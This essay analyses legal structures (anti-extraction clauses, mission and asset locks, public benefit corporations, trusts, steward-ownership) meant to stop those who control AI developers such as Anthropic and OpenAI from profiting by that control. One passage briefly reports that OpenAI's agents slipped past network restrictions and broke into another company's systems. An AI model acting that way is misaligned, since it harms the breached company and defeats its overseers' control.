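# Can those who control AI companies be barred from profiting by that control? Anti-extraction clauses and mission-locked ownership

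## Control and profit in a company, and how law can separate them

The people who control a company normally also profit from it, because an ordinary share carries both control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the powers to appoint and remove directors, approve or block major decisions, and change the governing documents. Cash-flow rights are rights to money from the company, through dividends, a rise in the value of its shares or the proceeds of a sale.

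Several AI developers have tried to break that link. They want final control to rest with people who do not profit from it, so that money cannot sway decisions such as whether a new model is safe to release. Most of the legal tools for this are much older than the AI industry. Lawyers created them for charities, family property and founders who did not want their firms sold.

### One company, two arrangements

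Millbrook is an invented company that makes water filters. It sells a cheap filter to villages at almost no margin and an expensive one to hotels, and it makes a profit of $1 million a year. Ana, the founder, owns all 100 shares. A larger rival offers $20 million for the company and says openly that it plans to drop the cheap filter. Ana alone decides whether to sell, and she would receive the full $20 million if she did. She may well refuse, but the villages depend on her being willing to turn down twenty years' profit in a single payment.

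Still, the ordinary arrangement has much in its favor. If Ana overspends or builds a filter nobody wants, she loses her own money. Someone who controls a company but has no money in it lacks that incentive to avoid mistakes.

Now suppose Ana turns her 100 shares into non-voting shares, which still carry all of the profit, and sells 60 of them to investors. Millbrook also issues one new share with all of the votes and no claim to any money, and Ana gives it to three trustees. The rival makes the same offer. Ana and the investors would share $20 million from a sale, but the trustees would get nothing whether or not they sold, so they can weigh the villages against the price with no financial stake of their own. The split removes one reason for a bad decision, but the trustees might still sell, perhaps because Millbrook is failing, and they might be wrong to.

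People can also get round the split, because it applies only to shares. If one trustee's husband buys ten of the non-voting shares, a sale is worth $2 million to her household. If the rival promises another trustee a well-paid consultancy, he too stands to gain from a sale. Both are cases of extraction, which means turning control of an organisation into personal financial gain by any route, including inflated salaries and contracts with friendly suppliers. An anti-extraction clause is a legally binding term that bars those who hold control, and those connected with them, from profiting by it. Such a clause does not restrict Millbrook's outside investors, who have no control to convert into money and may earn as much as the filters bring in.

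Two other devices are often described the same way, but neither has the same effect. The first is a mission lock, which is any legal device that makes an organisation's stated purpose hard to change or abandon. Millbrook's charter might commit it to supplying villages with filters and give an outside charity a veto over any change. The trustees could fully honour that commitment and still make one of themselves rich by buying every pump from that trustee's firm at double the market price.

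An asset lock is a rule that an organisation's assets may never pass to private owners, even when it is sold or wound up. If Ana and the investors gave up their shares and Millbrook adopted an asset lock, its factory, patents and savings would stay out of private hands permanently. But the directors could still stop serving villages, sell only to hotels, and keep the profits in the company's account. The lock would not prevent this, because no assets would pass to private owners. Someone designing a structure for Millbrook would therefore have to decide whether she worries more about private owners taking the assets or about the company abandoning its purpose, and might well need more than one device.

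### The legal forms

In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, the directors of an ordinary business corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders. They may look after employees or customers only as a means to that end. When control of the company is up for sale, their duty narrows to getting the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. A stockholder who thinks the directors have failed can sue for herself or, in a "derivative" suit, on the company's behalf. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for derivative suits involving an ordinary corporation, according to Open Casebook.

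A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Directors and staff can draw reasonable salaries, but the surplus goes back into the organisation's work. Hansmann argued that people choose this form because of contract failure, an explanation that *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* treats as the leading economic theory. Sometimes a buyer cannot judge what she has paid for, as when a donor pays to feed strangers abroad, and a seller who could keep the savings would be tempted to skimp. The constraint weakens that temptation, so the donor has more reason to trust the nonprofit. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that rankings now tell students plenty about universities, while dental practices, whose patients can judge very little,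 are mostly for-profit. According to the post, a shared purpose explains the form better. This objection concerns why nonprofits exist and succeed, and doesn't change the constraint itself. The constraint's weaker part is its enforcement. In the United States, it is mainly the state attorney general who can sue, sometimes directors or members, and seldom donors or the people whom the nonprofit serves. A nonprofit also cannot raise money from investors who want a stake, because it has no shares to sell.

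The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC can pay dividends like any other company. Its directors may own its stock, and owning it does not by itself give them a conflict of interest when they balance these interests. They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Stockholders can also vote to drop the PBC status. A PBC charter therefore allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit, but it does little to make them do so and nothing to stop them from profiting.

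That permission does matter, though, especially when somebody wants to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duty by refusing a price so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum. In a PBC they could have weighed more than the price. A Delaware court confirmed the point on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*, a case about MPower Financing, a student lender that had run short of cash. Its independent directors approved a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the court held that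 PBC directors have no *Revlon* duty and dismissed the claim. The stockholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested, and had challenged only the search for a better offer, not how the directors balanced the interests at stake. The statute protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, whether to sell or to refuse.

In a trust, one person hands property to trustees, who become its legal owners but must use it for somebody else's benefit or for a charitable purpose. Trust law has long had a rule close to an anti-extraction clause. Trustees who make an unauthorised profit from their position must hand it over, even if the trust lost nothing. The document that creates the trust can relax this rule, and it usually allows the trustees a fee. If trustees break the terms, the beneficiaries can sue, and for a charitable trust the attorney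 general can. A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries, so nobody has an obvious claim if the trustees breach that purpose. It therefore needs an enforcer, a person or office with the legal right to sue them. Trustees can hold company shares like any other property, and can control a company through the votes those shares carry.

Share classes are the most flexible of these tools. A charter can create several kinds of share with different votes and different claims on money. Founders of technology companies commonly give their own shares ten votes each and everyone else's one, so they keep control even after selling most of the stock. Those founders still stand to profit, but a charter can also create a share that carries votes and no claim on money, like the one Millbrook's trustees hold. Stockholders can normally sue whether or not their stock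 has votes, but a suit has to rest on a breach of duty or of the charter. Unequal voting is not in itself a breach, since the buyers accepted those terms when they took their shares.

### Steward-ownership

The steward-ownership movement has tried to combine these parts into a general model. *Steward Ownership Hybrid Structures Beyond Noble Purposes* (Cools and Bueken, 2025) traces the model's two principles to the Purpose Foundation. Under self-determination, control lies with people closely connected to the company, who cannot sell that control or leave it to their heirs (Purpose Economy, *UK Stories of Purpose*). Under purpose-orientation, profits serve the company's purpose. The company reinvests them, gives them away or uses them to cover the cost of capital, and shareholders cannot extract them.

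*Beyond Ownership As Usual* (Manelli, Pek and colleagues, 2025) puts the principles in more legal terms. It describes a steward-owned company as one that separates control rights from economic rights and has an asset lock. By its account, ordinary corporations and benefit corporations have neither feature, and cooperatives usually lack both. Stewards may draw a salary but no dividends. The paper's example is Bosch, the German engineering group. A trust company run by ten stewards holds 93% of the votes, a charitable foundation holds 92% of the shares that carry economic rights, and the Bosch family holds the rest of both.

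The movement wants control to stay with insiders, who are also the people most likely to own part of the company. In 2018 Sharetribe, a Finnish software firm that Manelli and colleagues also describe, split each of its original shares into one steward share, with a vote but no right to money, and nine founder shares, with a right to money but no vote. Control now stays with people who work in the business, but a founder who works there can hold both kinds of share, and so have both a vote and a financial stake. Sharetribe reduces this problem by restricting what the economic shares can pay out. Without some such limit, a company could claim to have completely separated votes from money while its controllers still had every reason to care about the share price.

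### Why AI developers face the question

A charity could avoid most of this by never taking investors' money. Developers of the most capable AI models have not found that possible, because the computing costs too much. They raise the money from investors, who expect a return. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Together with a private placement, the sale raised $107.3 billion for the company and its founders at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Earlier that month, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the company's commitments to pay for computing at $895.4 billion.

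Yet the same developers hold that some decisions ought to go against those investors' interest, at least in the short run. The standard example is holding back a model. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned them that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less careful rivals, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Waiting could cost the company a lot of revenue, since the same article reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's total. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down how much it would give up for safety. The prospectus is poor evidence on this point, because companies write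 prospectuses to sell shares and avoid lawsuits. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the real test will come if public benefit turns out to be expensive.

Anthropic combines nearly all the tools described above, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is a Delaware PBC. A body of trustees whom the company describes as "financially disinterested" generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, through a share with no economic rights. Anthropic's Class N stock, which goes mainly to business partners, has economic rights but no general votes. Listing has made it far easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty, because the stake they need fell from 2% of the company, or $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the $83 offering price. People who own no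 stock cannot bring this claim, even if a model harms them.

The seven founders hold a single share through their own company. It carries 50.1% of the general votes and no right to any money. That share alone resembles Millbrook's, but the founders also own ordinary stock. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites a Reuters estimate that this stock was worth about $20 billion per founder at the offering price.

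## The case for barring those in control from financial gain, and what a clause must say

The case for barring those who control an AI company from owning its stock starts from how little anyone else can do to check their decisions. A founder with $20 billion of stock may still make the right decision about a dangerous model, but the evidence about the model's safety is inside the company that built it, and is hard to interpret even there. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents slipped past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of another company's systems. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Outside evaluators know less than those engineers did, and at present they can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

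The public therefore has to rely on the judgement of whoever decides, and if that person has a financial stake in the company, she stands to lose money by being cautious. An auditor can find out whether she owns shares, but no outsider can see how much they influenced her decision. Barring her from owning shares removes one source of bias through a rule that outsiders can verify without second-guessing the decision itself.

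### What a six-month delay costs a director

Suppose a director owns 0.05% of a company worth $1 trillion, a stake worth $500 million. The board is deciding whether to hold back a new model for six months of further tests, and everyone expects the delay to cut the company's value by 5%. She would lose $25 million. A second director has no stake in the company and receives a fixed fee of $400,000 a year, so she will get $200,000 for those six months however she votes.

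The first director's stake gives her some reason to be careful, because a disaster that destroyed the company would cost her all $500 million. Financially, she gains from waiting only if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than five percentage points. But suppose the disaster would also do $9 trillion of damage to people outside the company. The total at risk is then $10 trillion, and the benefit of the delay exceeds its $50 billion cost if it lowers the chance by more than half a percentage point. If the tests would lower it by two points, the delay saves the world an expected $200 billion, four times its cost, but still leaves the director $15 million worse off on average.

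The size of that gap depends on the damage outside the company, and the $9 trillion figure for it is only an assumption. If a disaster hurt only shareholders, her interest and everyone else's would be the same. Customers also lose something by waiting for the model, so the true threshold for delay is higher than half a point. Neither correction fixes the basic problem that the value of her shares reflects the company's losses and little else.

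The second director has no money at stake in the vote, provided she cannot lose her seat over it. If investors can remove her and she expects to serve five more years, voting for the delay puts $2 million of fees at risk. That is much less than $25 million, but it may matter a lot if she lives on the fees.

### Glaeser and Shleifer's model

Economists developed a formal version of this argument to explain nonprofits. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why even a selfish entrepreneur might give up the right to her firm's profits. In their model, a customer pays her a price P before she chooses the product's quality q, and no court can tell good quality from bad. Quality costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the one before. She also bears a non-monetary loss of b for each unit by which quality falls short of a benchmark q∗, perhaps because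 her reputation suffers or because she cares about the customer.

In a for-profit firm she keeps the surplus as cash, so she maximises

P − c(q) − b(q∗ − q).

She improves the product until one more unit of quality would cost more than the b it saves her. Writing c′(q) for the cost of that extra unit, she stops where

c′(q) = b.

In a nonprofit she can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays, and a dollar spent this way is worth only d to her, where d is less than 1. She now maximises

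d[P − c(q)] − b(q∗ − q),

and stops where

d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d.

Since b/d is larger than b, she chooses higher quality. (The paper's main text calls the cost function concave, but the result requires a convex one, and the proof in the appendix uses one.) If c(q) is q²/2, for example, quality is b in the for-profit firm and b/d in the nonprofit. The nonprofit's quality is a quarter higher when d is 0.8 and twice as high when d is 0.5.

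If q stands for safety, the model implies that denying a controller cash profits reduces her incentive to skimp on safety but doesn't remove it. A dollar saved on testing is still worth d to her, and d stays above zero as long as she can turn the company's money into anything she enjoys. An anti-extraction clause is meant to make d as low as possible. Weaker financial incentives let a concern for safety count for more, but they don't create one. If b is zero, because she doesn't care about safety and her reputation wouldn't suffer, she chooses the same low level of safety in both kinds of firm.

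The entrepreneur gives up the cash because customers expect better quality from a nonprofit and pay more for it, by an amount m per unit. Let Q be the quality that a nonprofit would deliver, q the quality of a for-profit firm, and S the nonprofit's surplus. She prefers nonprofit status when

(b + m)(Q − q) − [c(Q) − c(q)] > (1 − d)S.

The left side is what she gains from a promise that customers believe, and the right side is what she loses by taking the surplus as perquisites. The right side grows with the surplus, so Glaeser and Shleifer expect few very profitable firms to be nonprofits. An AI developer's temptation to undo the arrangement therefore grows as the company succeeds. The left side is also a problem, because m includes only what buyers will pay for. Many people whom a dangerous model might harm are not its customers, so a developer earns little by protecting them. So someone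 has to accept the constraint out of conviction, or a legislature has to impose it.

The mechanism also depends on nonprofit status being permanent. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that this status reassures nobody if the entrepreneur can collect the money, convert the firm to a for-profit and keep the surplus. They add that a governing board strengthens the commitment if its members have little interest in perks or no way to consume them.

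### Evidence from nursing homes

Nursing homes are a sensible place to look for these effects because patients and their families struggle to judge the care, much as outsiders struggle to judge an AI model. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when private-equity funds bought American nursing homes. Fund managers buy businesses mostly with borrowed money, usually sell them after three to seven years, and typically keep 20% of the gain, so they have a stronger incentive than most owners to raise profits quickly. The data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes, including 1,674 that funds bought in 128 deals, and 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans.

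The homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, so simply comparing death rates would mislead. Even adjusted for each patient's recorded illnesses, such a comparison showed a rise in the death rate of only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers therefore used the distance from each patient to the nearest homes. Most patients choose a home nearby, and living slightly closer to a fund-owned home than to another one has almost nothing to do with how ill a person is. For each patient, the researchers used the difference between those two distances to predict which kind of home she would enter. They also compared each home before and after its sale.

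By this method, going to a fund-owned home raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11% of the average rate. The researchers estimated about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. Gupta and colleagues reported the same 11% figure in a peer-reviewed version published in 2024. Staffing seems to explain part of the increase. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the more medical work, and deaths rose proportionally more among lower-risk patients than among the sickest.

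This evidence is strong, but it addresses a somewhat different question. Every home in the study was for-profit before and after its sale, so the results compare strong financial incentives with ordinary ones and provide no direct evidence about owners with no stake at all. The buyouts also left the homes with debt, which takes money from care whatever the owners want. The estimate applies to patients who go to the closest home, while some others were unharmed or even did better. Private-equity buyouts have improved products in other industries, mostly ones where customers can judge what they buy. The lesson for AI is that a stronger reward for profit did serious harm where buyers could not see quality.

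### Routes from control to money

The nursing homes also show why a ban on paying out profits would not be enough. Gupta and colleagues found that after a buyout, the homes' reported net income did not change, but their rent, "monitoring fees" to the funds and interest payments all rose, interest by more than 200%. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR Manorcare for about $6.3 billion, sold its buildings four years later for $6.1 billion, and left it paying rent on them. The chain entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

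People who control an AI developer could turn that control into money by at least six routes.

| Route | Example | Term that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions | The company pays a dividend on shares that a trustee owns | Banned interests |
| Share value | A director's shares rise after she votes to release a model early | Banned interests |
| Pay and perks | The board grants itself stock options or triples its own fees | Pay set by outsiders |
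| Deals with connected parties | The company rents computing from a firm that a trustee's brother owns | Covered persons; void transactions |
| Sale of control, or conversion | Trustees sell the share that carries the votes, or convert a nonprofit into a company that gives them stock | Amendment |
| Rewards after office | A buyer hires a director at a high salary a year after she approved the sale | Period after office |

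Selling control or carrying out a conversion can be worth far more than the other kinds of gain, because it turns every future year's profit into a single payment. Rewards given after a director leaves office are probably the hardest to detect, because no money changes hands while the director is making decisions and the promise may never be written down.

### An illustrative clause

American charity law is already meant to block several of these routes. Its tax rules include a version of the nondistribution constraint, which lawyers call the ban on private inurement. The traditional sanction is to revoke the charity's tax exemption, which hurts the charity and leaves the money with the person who took it. In 1996 Congress added a tax on that person. Under the US Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* (2018), a benefit is excessive to the extent that it is worth more than what the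 organisation received in return.

Say a charity pays its chief executive $1 million for work worth $600,000. The excess is $400,000, and she owes a 25% tax on it, or $100,000. If she does not undo the transaction in time, she owes another 200% of the excess, or $800,000. Managers who knowingly approved the payment owe 10% of the excess, but the law caps their combined tax at $20,000 per transaction.

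These rules still let an insider do business with the charity at the full market price. That is too lenient for a trillion-dollar AI company, because market pay for a chief executive may include a large block of stock. The eight terms below sketch a stricter rule for a company whose final control rests with trustees or directors.

> *Covered persons.* This clause covers every trustee, director and senior officer, and anyone else with substantial influence over the company. It also covers their spouses, parents, children and siblings, and any business or trust in which these people together hold more than 10%.

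The US Code likewise covers people based on their influence rather than their job title, and it includes their siblings and siblings' spouses. Its threshold for a connected business is 35%, which would be too high here because the clause would not cover a $10 billion supplier in which a trustee held a 30% stake worth $3 billion. Whether to cover senior officers is a harder choice, because they expect stock and can get it from a rival. A company could exempt them to make recruiting easier, but only if none of them has a vote on the decisions the clause is meant to protect.

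> *Banned interests.* No covered person may hold anything whose value depends on the value of the company, or of its competitors, suppliers or major customers.

This wording covers options, convertible loans and profit shares as well as stock. It should include competitors because a director with shares in a rival would profit from delay, and so have a reason to find a safe model dangerous. The conflict-of-interest law for federal officials mostly works by recusal. An official may not take part in a matter that affects her own finances, or those of her spouse, her minor children or a firm with which she is discussing a job. Recusal suits someone with one conflict among many duties, but a director with stock in her own company would have to sit out nearly every important vote, so the clause requires her to sell the stock. The clause can safely exempt diversified funds. If she has $2 million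 in a fund that keeps 2% of its money in the company, a 5% fall in the company's value costs her $2,000.

> *Pay.* Covered persons receive a fixed cash fee. A panel that they do not appoint sets it, by comparison with senior public offices.

A fixed fee is close to what nonprofits already do. Nonprofit hospitals paid their chiefs more through salary and less through bonuses than for-profit hospitals did, according to a comparison by Ballou and Weisbrod described in a research digest from SIOE, a society for institutional and organisational economics. The clause specifies whose pay the fee is compared with, because pay at other AI companies would be a very generous benchmark. Even a fixed fee can distort decisions if it is large enough, since a trustee on $5 million a year has a strong reason to avoid annoying whoever can replace her. Fees have also caused controversy at the trust that controls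 Hershey, the chocolate maker.

> For five years after leaving office, a covered person may not accept money, work or investment from the company, from anyone who buys it, or from anyone who gained from a decision she took part in. She may not accept a promise of such a reward at any time.

The five-year period comes from the excess-benefit tax, which applies to anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the five years before a transaction. The federal rules on former officials are weaker for this purpose, because they stop many senior people from lobbying their old agencies for a year or two but generally let them take the salary. A long ban would put off mid-career candidates who know the industry best, and the company might have to pay former trustees a modest allowance during the ban.

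> *Forfeiture.* A person who breaches this clause hands over the whole gain and loses her office and any unpaid fees.

Under the US Code, an insider who receives an excess benefit from a charity has to undo it as far as possible and leave the charity no worse off than if she had dealt with it under the highest fiduciary standards. Repayment alone is a poor deterrent, because a person who might escape notice has little to lose by trying. Adding a charge of 25% of the benefit makes the attempt unprofitable on average only if the chance of discovery is above 80%. With a charge of 200%, the chance only has to be above one in three. A private clause probably cannot copy those charges, since courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms whose purpose is to punish. The threat of losing office helps, but the clause still depends heavily on discovery, so it should require covered persons to show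 an outside auditor their holdings and income every year.

> *Void transactions.* Any deal that gives a covered person a banned benefit is void, even at a fair price.

Excess-benefit cases depend on valuation, and experts can disagree about a fair price for years. Pension law avoids some of these disputes because the US Code's *Tax on prohibited transactions* charges 15% a year on the whole amount involved in a forbidden deal, not just the excess over a fair price. Making such deals void also covers the whole transaction. This works well for a lease or a supply contract with a trustee's own firm, but badly for shares that a director buys on a stock exchange, because the seller is a stranger who has done nothing wrong. For those shares, the company would have to rely on forfeiture.

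> *Amendment.* No covered person may receive anything for transferring control or for changing this clause. A change needs the enforcer's consent, takes effect after five years, and never benefits anyone who held office when it passed.

Without this term the others offer little protection, because the people they bind could vote to release themselves. The five-year wait means directors who want to relax the rules would be doing it for their successors. It also means a badly drafted term stays in force for at least five years, which could hurt a company in an industry that changes every few months. That is a reason to keep the clause short and limit it to money.

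> *Enforcer.* An outside body may inspect the company's records and sue over any breach. Covered persons may not appoint this body or decide its funding. Its members are also covered persons.

A company's stockholders may welcome a breach, since those who want a faster release gain from a director who wants one too. The enforcer therefore needs its own legal standing, perhaps through a single share with no claim on money, and a budget that the board cannot cut. It also should not have to prove what a director knew. According to *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, an IRS manual for examiners, the agency must prove that a manager knew a transaction was excessive, and a professional's reasoned written opinion will usually protect the manager even if the opinion turns out to be wrong. Any well-advised director could obtain such an opinion, so the clause should instead require covered persons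 to show that a benefit was permitted.

### Poor oversight, and motives other than money

Economists have long worried that people with no financial stake in an organisation will run it carelessly or for their own comfort. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) observes that nonprofits have no owners, that their boards usually choose their own successors, and that managers enjoy "a degree of autonomy that is almost unparalleled in the economy". In his model, the most influential employees gradually take over, especially as the organisation grows rich and needs its donors less. He thinks this is how American universities came to serve professors and hospitals came to serve their leading doctors.

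The equivalent employees at an AI developer are its senior researchers and executives, many of whom own stock. A board with no stake could therefore drift towards its staff's wishes and come to care about the share price. Glaeser considers the damage to nonprofits modest, because looting of endowments is very rare and competition for customers and donors keeps most organisations reasonably honest. Competition is less reassuring in AI, where it is one of the pressures that disinterested control is supposed to resist.

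Evidence from ordinary companies agrees with the theory. Bhagat and Bolton (2019) report that, of the governance measures they tested, directors' stock ownership had the most consistent positive relation to a company's later performance. The relation may not be causal, because directors may hold more stock in companies they expect to do well. Performance here means results for investors. If owning shares does make directors work harder for investors, that is a reason to have shareholding directors decide budgets and hiring, and to keep them out of decisions where investors' interests conflict with safety. A company could give people without a financial stake the final say over a short list of matters, such as releasing a model, and leave the rest to an ordinary board. This division would be hard to maintain, because a board that controls the testing budget has a lot of influence over what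 the testers find.

Controllers can also have something to lose besides money. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each consequential decision recorded with the name of the person responsible and of anyone who objected beforehand. They also want the objectors' pay and promotion not to depend on the decision going ahead. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, this raises b, the personal cost of cutting corners, whereas a ban on shareholding lowers d. The two measures are compatible, and a structure that relies on the ban alone leaves b unchanged. Raising b is difficult because nobody has a good measure of benefit to humanity. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a company cannot reward its guardians for pursuing such an open-ended goal, and that they may therefore do too much as well as too little.

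Status, power and ideology are harder to deal with than carelessness. A founder may want to be first for fame, or may believe that the world is safer if her company wins. Neither motive depends on owning shares. In the model, such motives push b towards zero or below, and lowering d then does not make her cautious. It may even make matters worse, because dividing b by a smaller d magnifies every non-financial motive, including the bad ones. A controller who receives a fixed fee and has strong convictions has no financial reason to compromise, whether she believes the AI model must be released tomorrow or never. An anti-extraction clause can address only financial motives, while the others depend on who chooses the controllers, how long they serve and who can dismiss them.

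## OpenAI's profit cap and its disinterested board, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity whose founding document ruled out private gain. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it in December 2015 with Elon Musk and others, partly because they feared that Google would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In an email earlier that year, Altman had suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit, while "the people working on it get startup-like compensation if it works". The email appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which legal experts, nonprofit groups and former employees sent to two attorneys general in April 2025 to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. From 2015 to 2025, OpenAI tried to combine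 the nonprofit with startup-like pay.

### The charter of 2015

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, reproduced in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Its fifth article imposes a nondistribution constraint, under which no part of OpenAI's income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. The article also imposes an asset lock, under which whatever remains if OpenAI is dissolved must go to another charity or to a government.

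The bylaws were looser. The directors were also the nonprofit's only members, so they elected and removed one another, and nobody else could amend the bylaws. They could not sell their memberships, which ruled out the most direct way of selling control. But they could draw a reasonable fee, and OpenAI could do business with a director's own company if the disinterested directors knew of the interest and approved the deal, or if the deal was fair.

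All of this protected the nonprofit's own property but did not stop it from setting up a separate company that paid profits to investors. OpenAI had no such plan at the time, and it indicated in its application for tax exemption that it did not intend to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

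### The capped-profit partnership

The founding donors pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit raised only $130.5 million in donations, far less than it needed for computing. In March, OpenAI therefore announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which could sell investors and employees a claim on future profits (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Every investor and employee signed a document accepting that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of principles about AGI, came before their financial interests. They had no assurance of being paid. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 warned that the partnership "may never make a profit" and that the nonprofit could reinvest all of the partnership's cash.

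OpenAI called the arrangement "capped-profit". Each investor could receive up to an agreed multiple of her investment, set at 100 for the first round, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing from her stake until her share of the profits passed that amount. If her share came to $3 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

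In a 2021 interview, Altman said that with very powerful AI systems "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". The cap removed that incentive only for profits beyond the limit. An investor whose stake had grown fortyfold still gained from every extra dollar, as she would have in an ordinary company.

Investors who came later got lower caps, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them separately. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now". Microsoft's terms fit that description. The software company invested $1 billion in July 2019, and by January 2023 it had committed $13 billion. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described documents that set out who would be paid and in what order:

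1. The first investors recover the capital they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft takes 49% until it has made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees also take 49%, until they have earned about $150 billion.
4. As each group reaches its limit, its share passes to the nonprofit.

Microsoft could thus receive at most $105 billion, or about eight times its investment. The table below applies these terms to two possible totals for the profits OpenAI ever pays out. It leaves out the first investors' capital, which was small by comparison, and assumes that the nonprofit gets any share not assigned to others.

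| Total profits paid out | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (no cap reached) | $53.5 billion | $40.5 billion | $6 billion |
| $1 trillion (both caps reached) | $105 billion | $150 billion | $745 billion |

In the smaller case, Microsoft receives three-quarters of profits until it recovers its money, which takes the first $17.3 billion. It then receives 49% of the remaining $82.7 billion, or $40.5 billion. The nonprofit receives 6% of the total, despite having founded the company and controlling it. In the larger case, the nonprofit receives almost three-quarters. Microsoft reaches its limit once OpenAI has paid out about $205 billion, and everyone else whose profits are capped reaches theirs at about $323 billion.

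When Kahn's article appeared, those sums looked remote. Investors were valuing OpenAI at $29 billion, and it was projected to lose $544.5 million in 2022 on revenue of under $30 million. By October 2025 its implied valuation was $500 billion. If total payouts had reached that amount, the nonprofit would have received $245 billion, or nearly half, under the 2023 terms. The comparison is rough, because a valuation is what buyers pay today for profits that may arrive over decades, and buyers in 2025 expected the cap to disappear. Still, whoever could remove the cap now stood to gain a great deal of money.

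First-round investors had also come within reach of their limit. At a valuation of $500 billion, anyone who had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion would have hit the 100-fold cap, provided later share issues had not diluted their stake.

OpenAI had reportedly begun to loosen the caps before then. The forum post cites 2023 reports by The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, and a cap of 100 times the original investment rises to about 619 times after ten. An investment that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach its cap.

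Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted from the start that the cap would matter much, writing to colleagues in July 2019 that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling OpenAI cloud computing than it could from its investment. The cap did not cover that income, because Microsoft would receive it as a supplier. GeekWire found her email among more than 200 court documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk's side had selected to support his case.

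### The 2019 voting rule

The cap limited what investors could earn. A separate rule in the 2019 announcement, an early example of an anti-extraction clause at an AI developer, applied to the people in control. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could "hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time". When the interests of investors or employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, "only board members without such stakes can vote", "including any decisions about making payouts to investors and employees".

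The board then had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Suppose three did, and the board had to decide whether to pay out $1 billion or spend it on safety research. Only the other five could vote, though the three could still attend and argue. The three could also vote on anything that did not count as a conflict. The words "may conflict" are broad enough to include the release of a risky model, but the announcement did not assign anyone outside the board to determine which decisions counted.

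The rule influenced behaviour. Altman took no stake in the partnership, and Fortune (2023) reported that his reason was to help keep a majority of the board independent. But the test was narrow, because a chief executive without shares counted as disinterested even though his career depended on the company's growth. Reid Hoffman, another director, was a harder case because his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. A rise in OpenAI's value would benefit the foundation but not make him richer.

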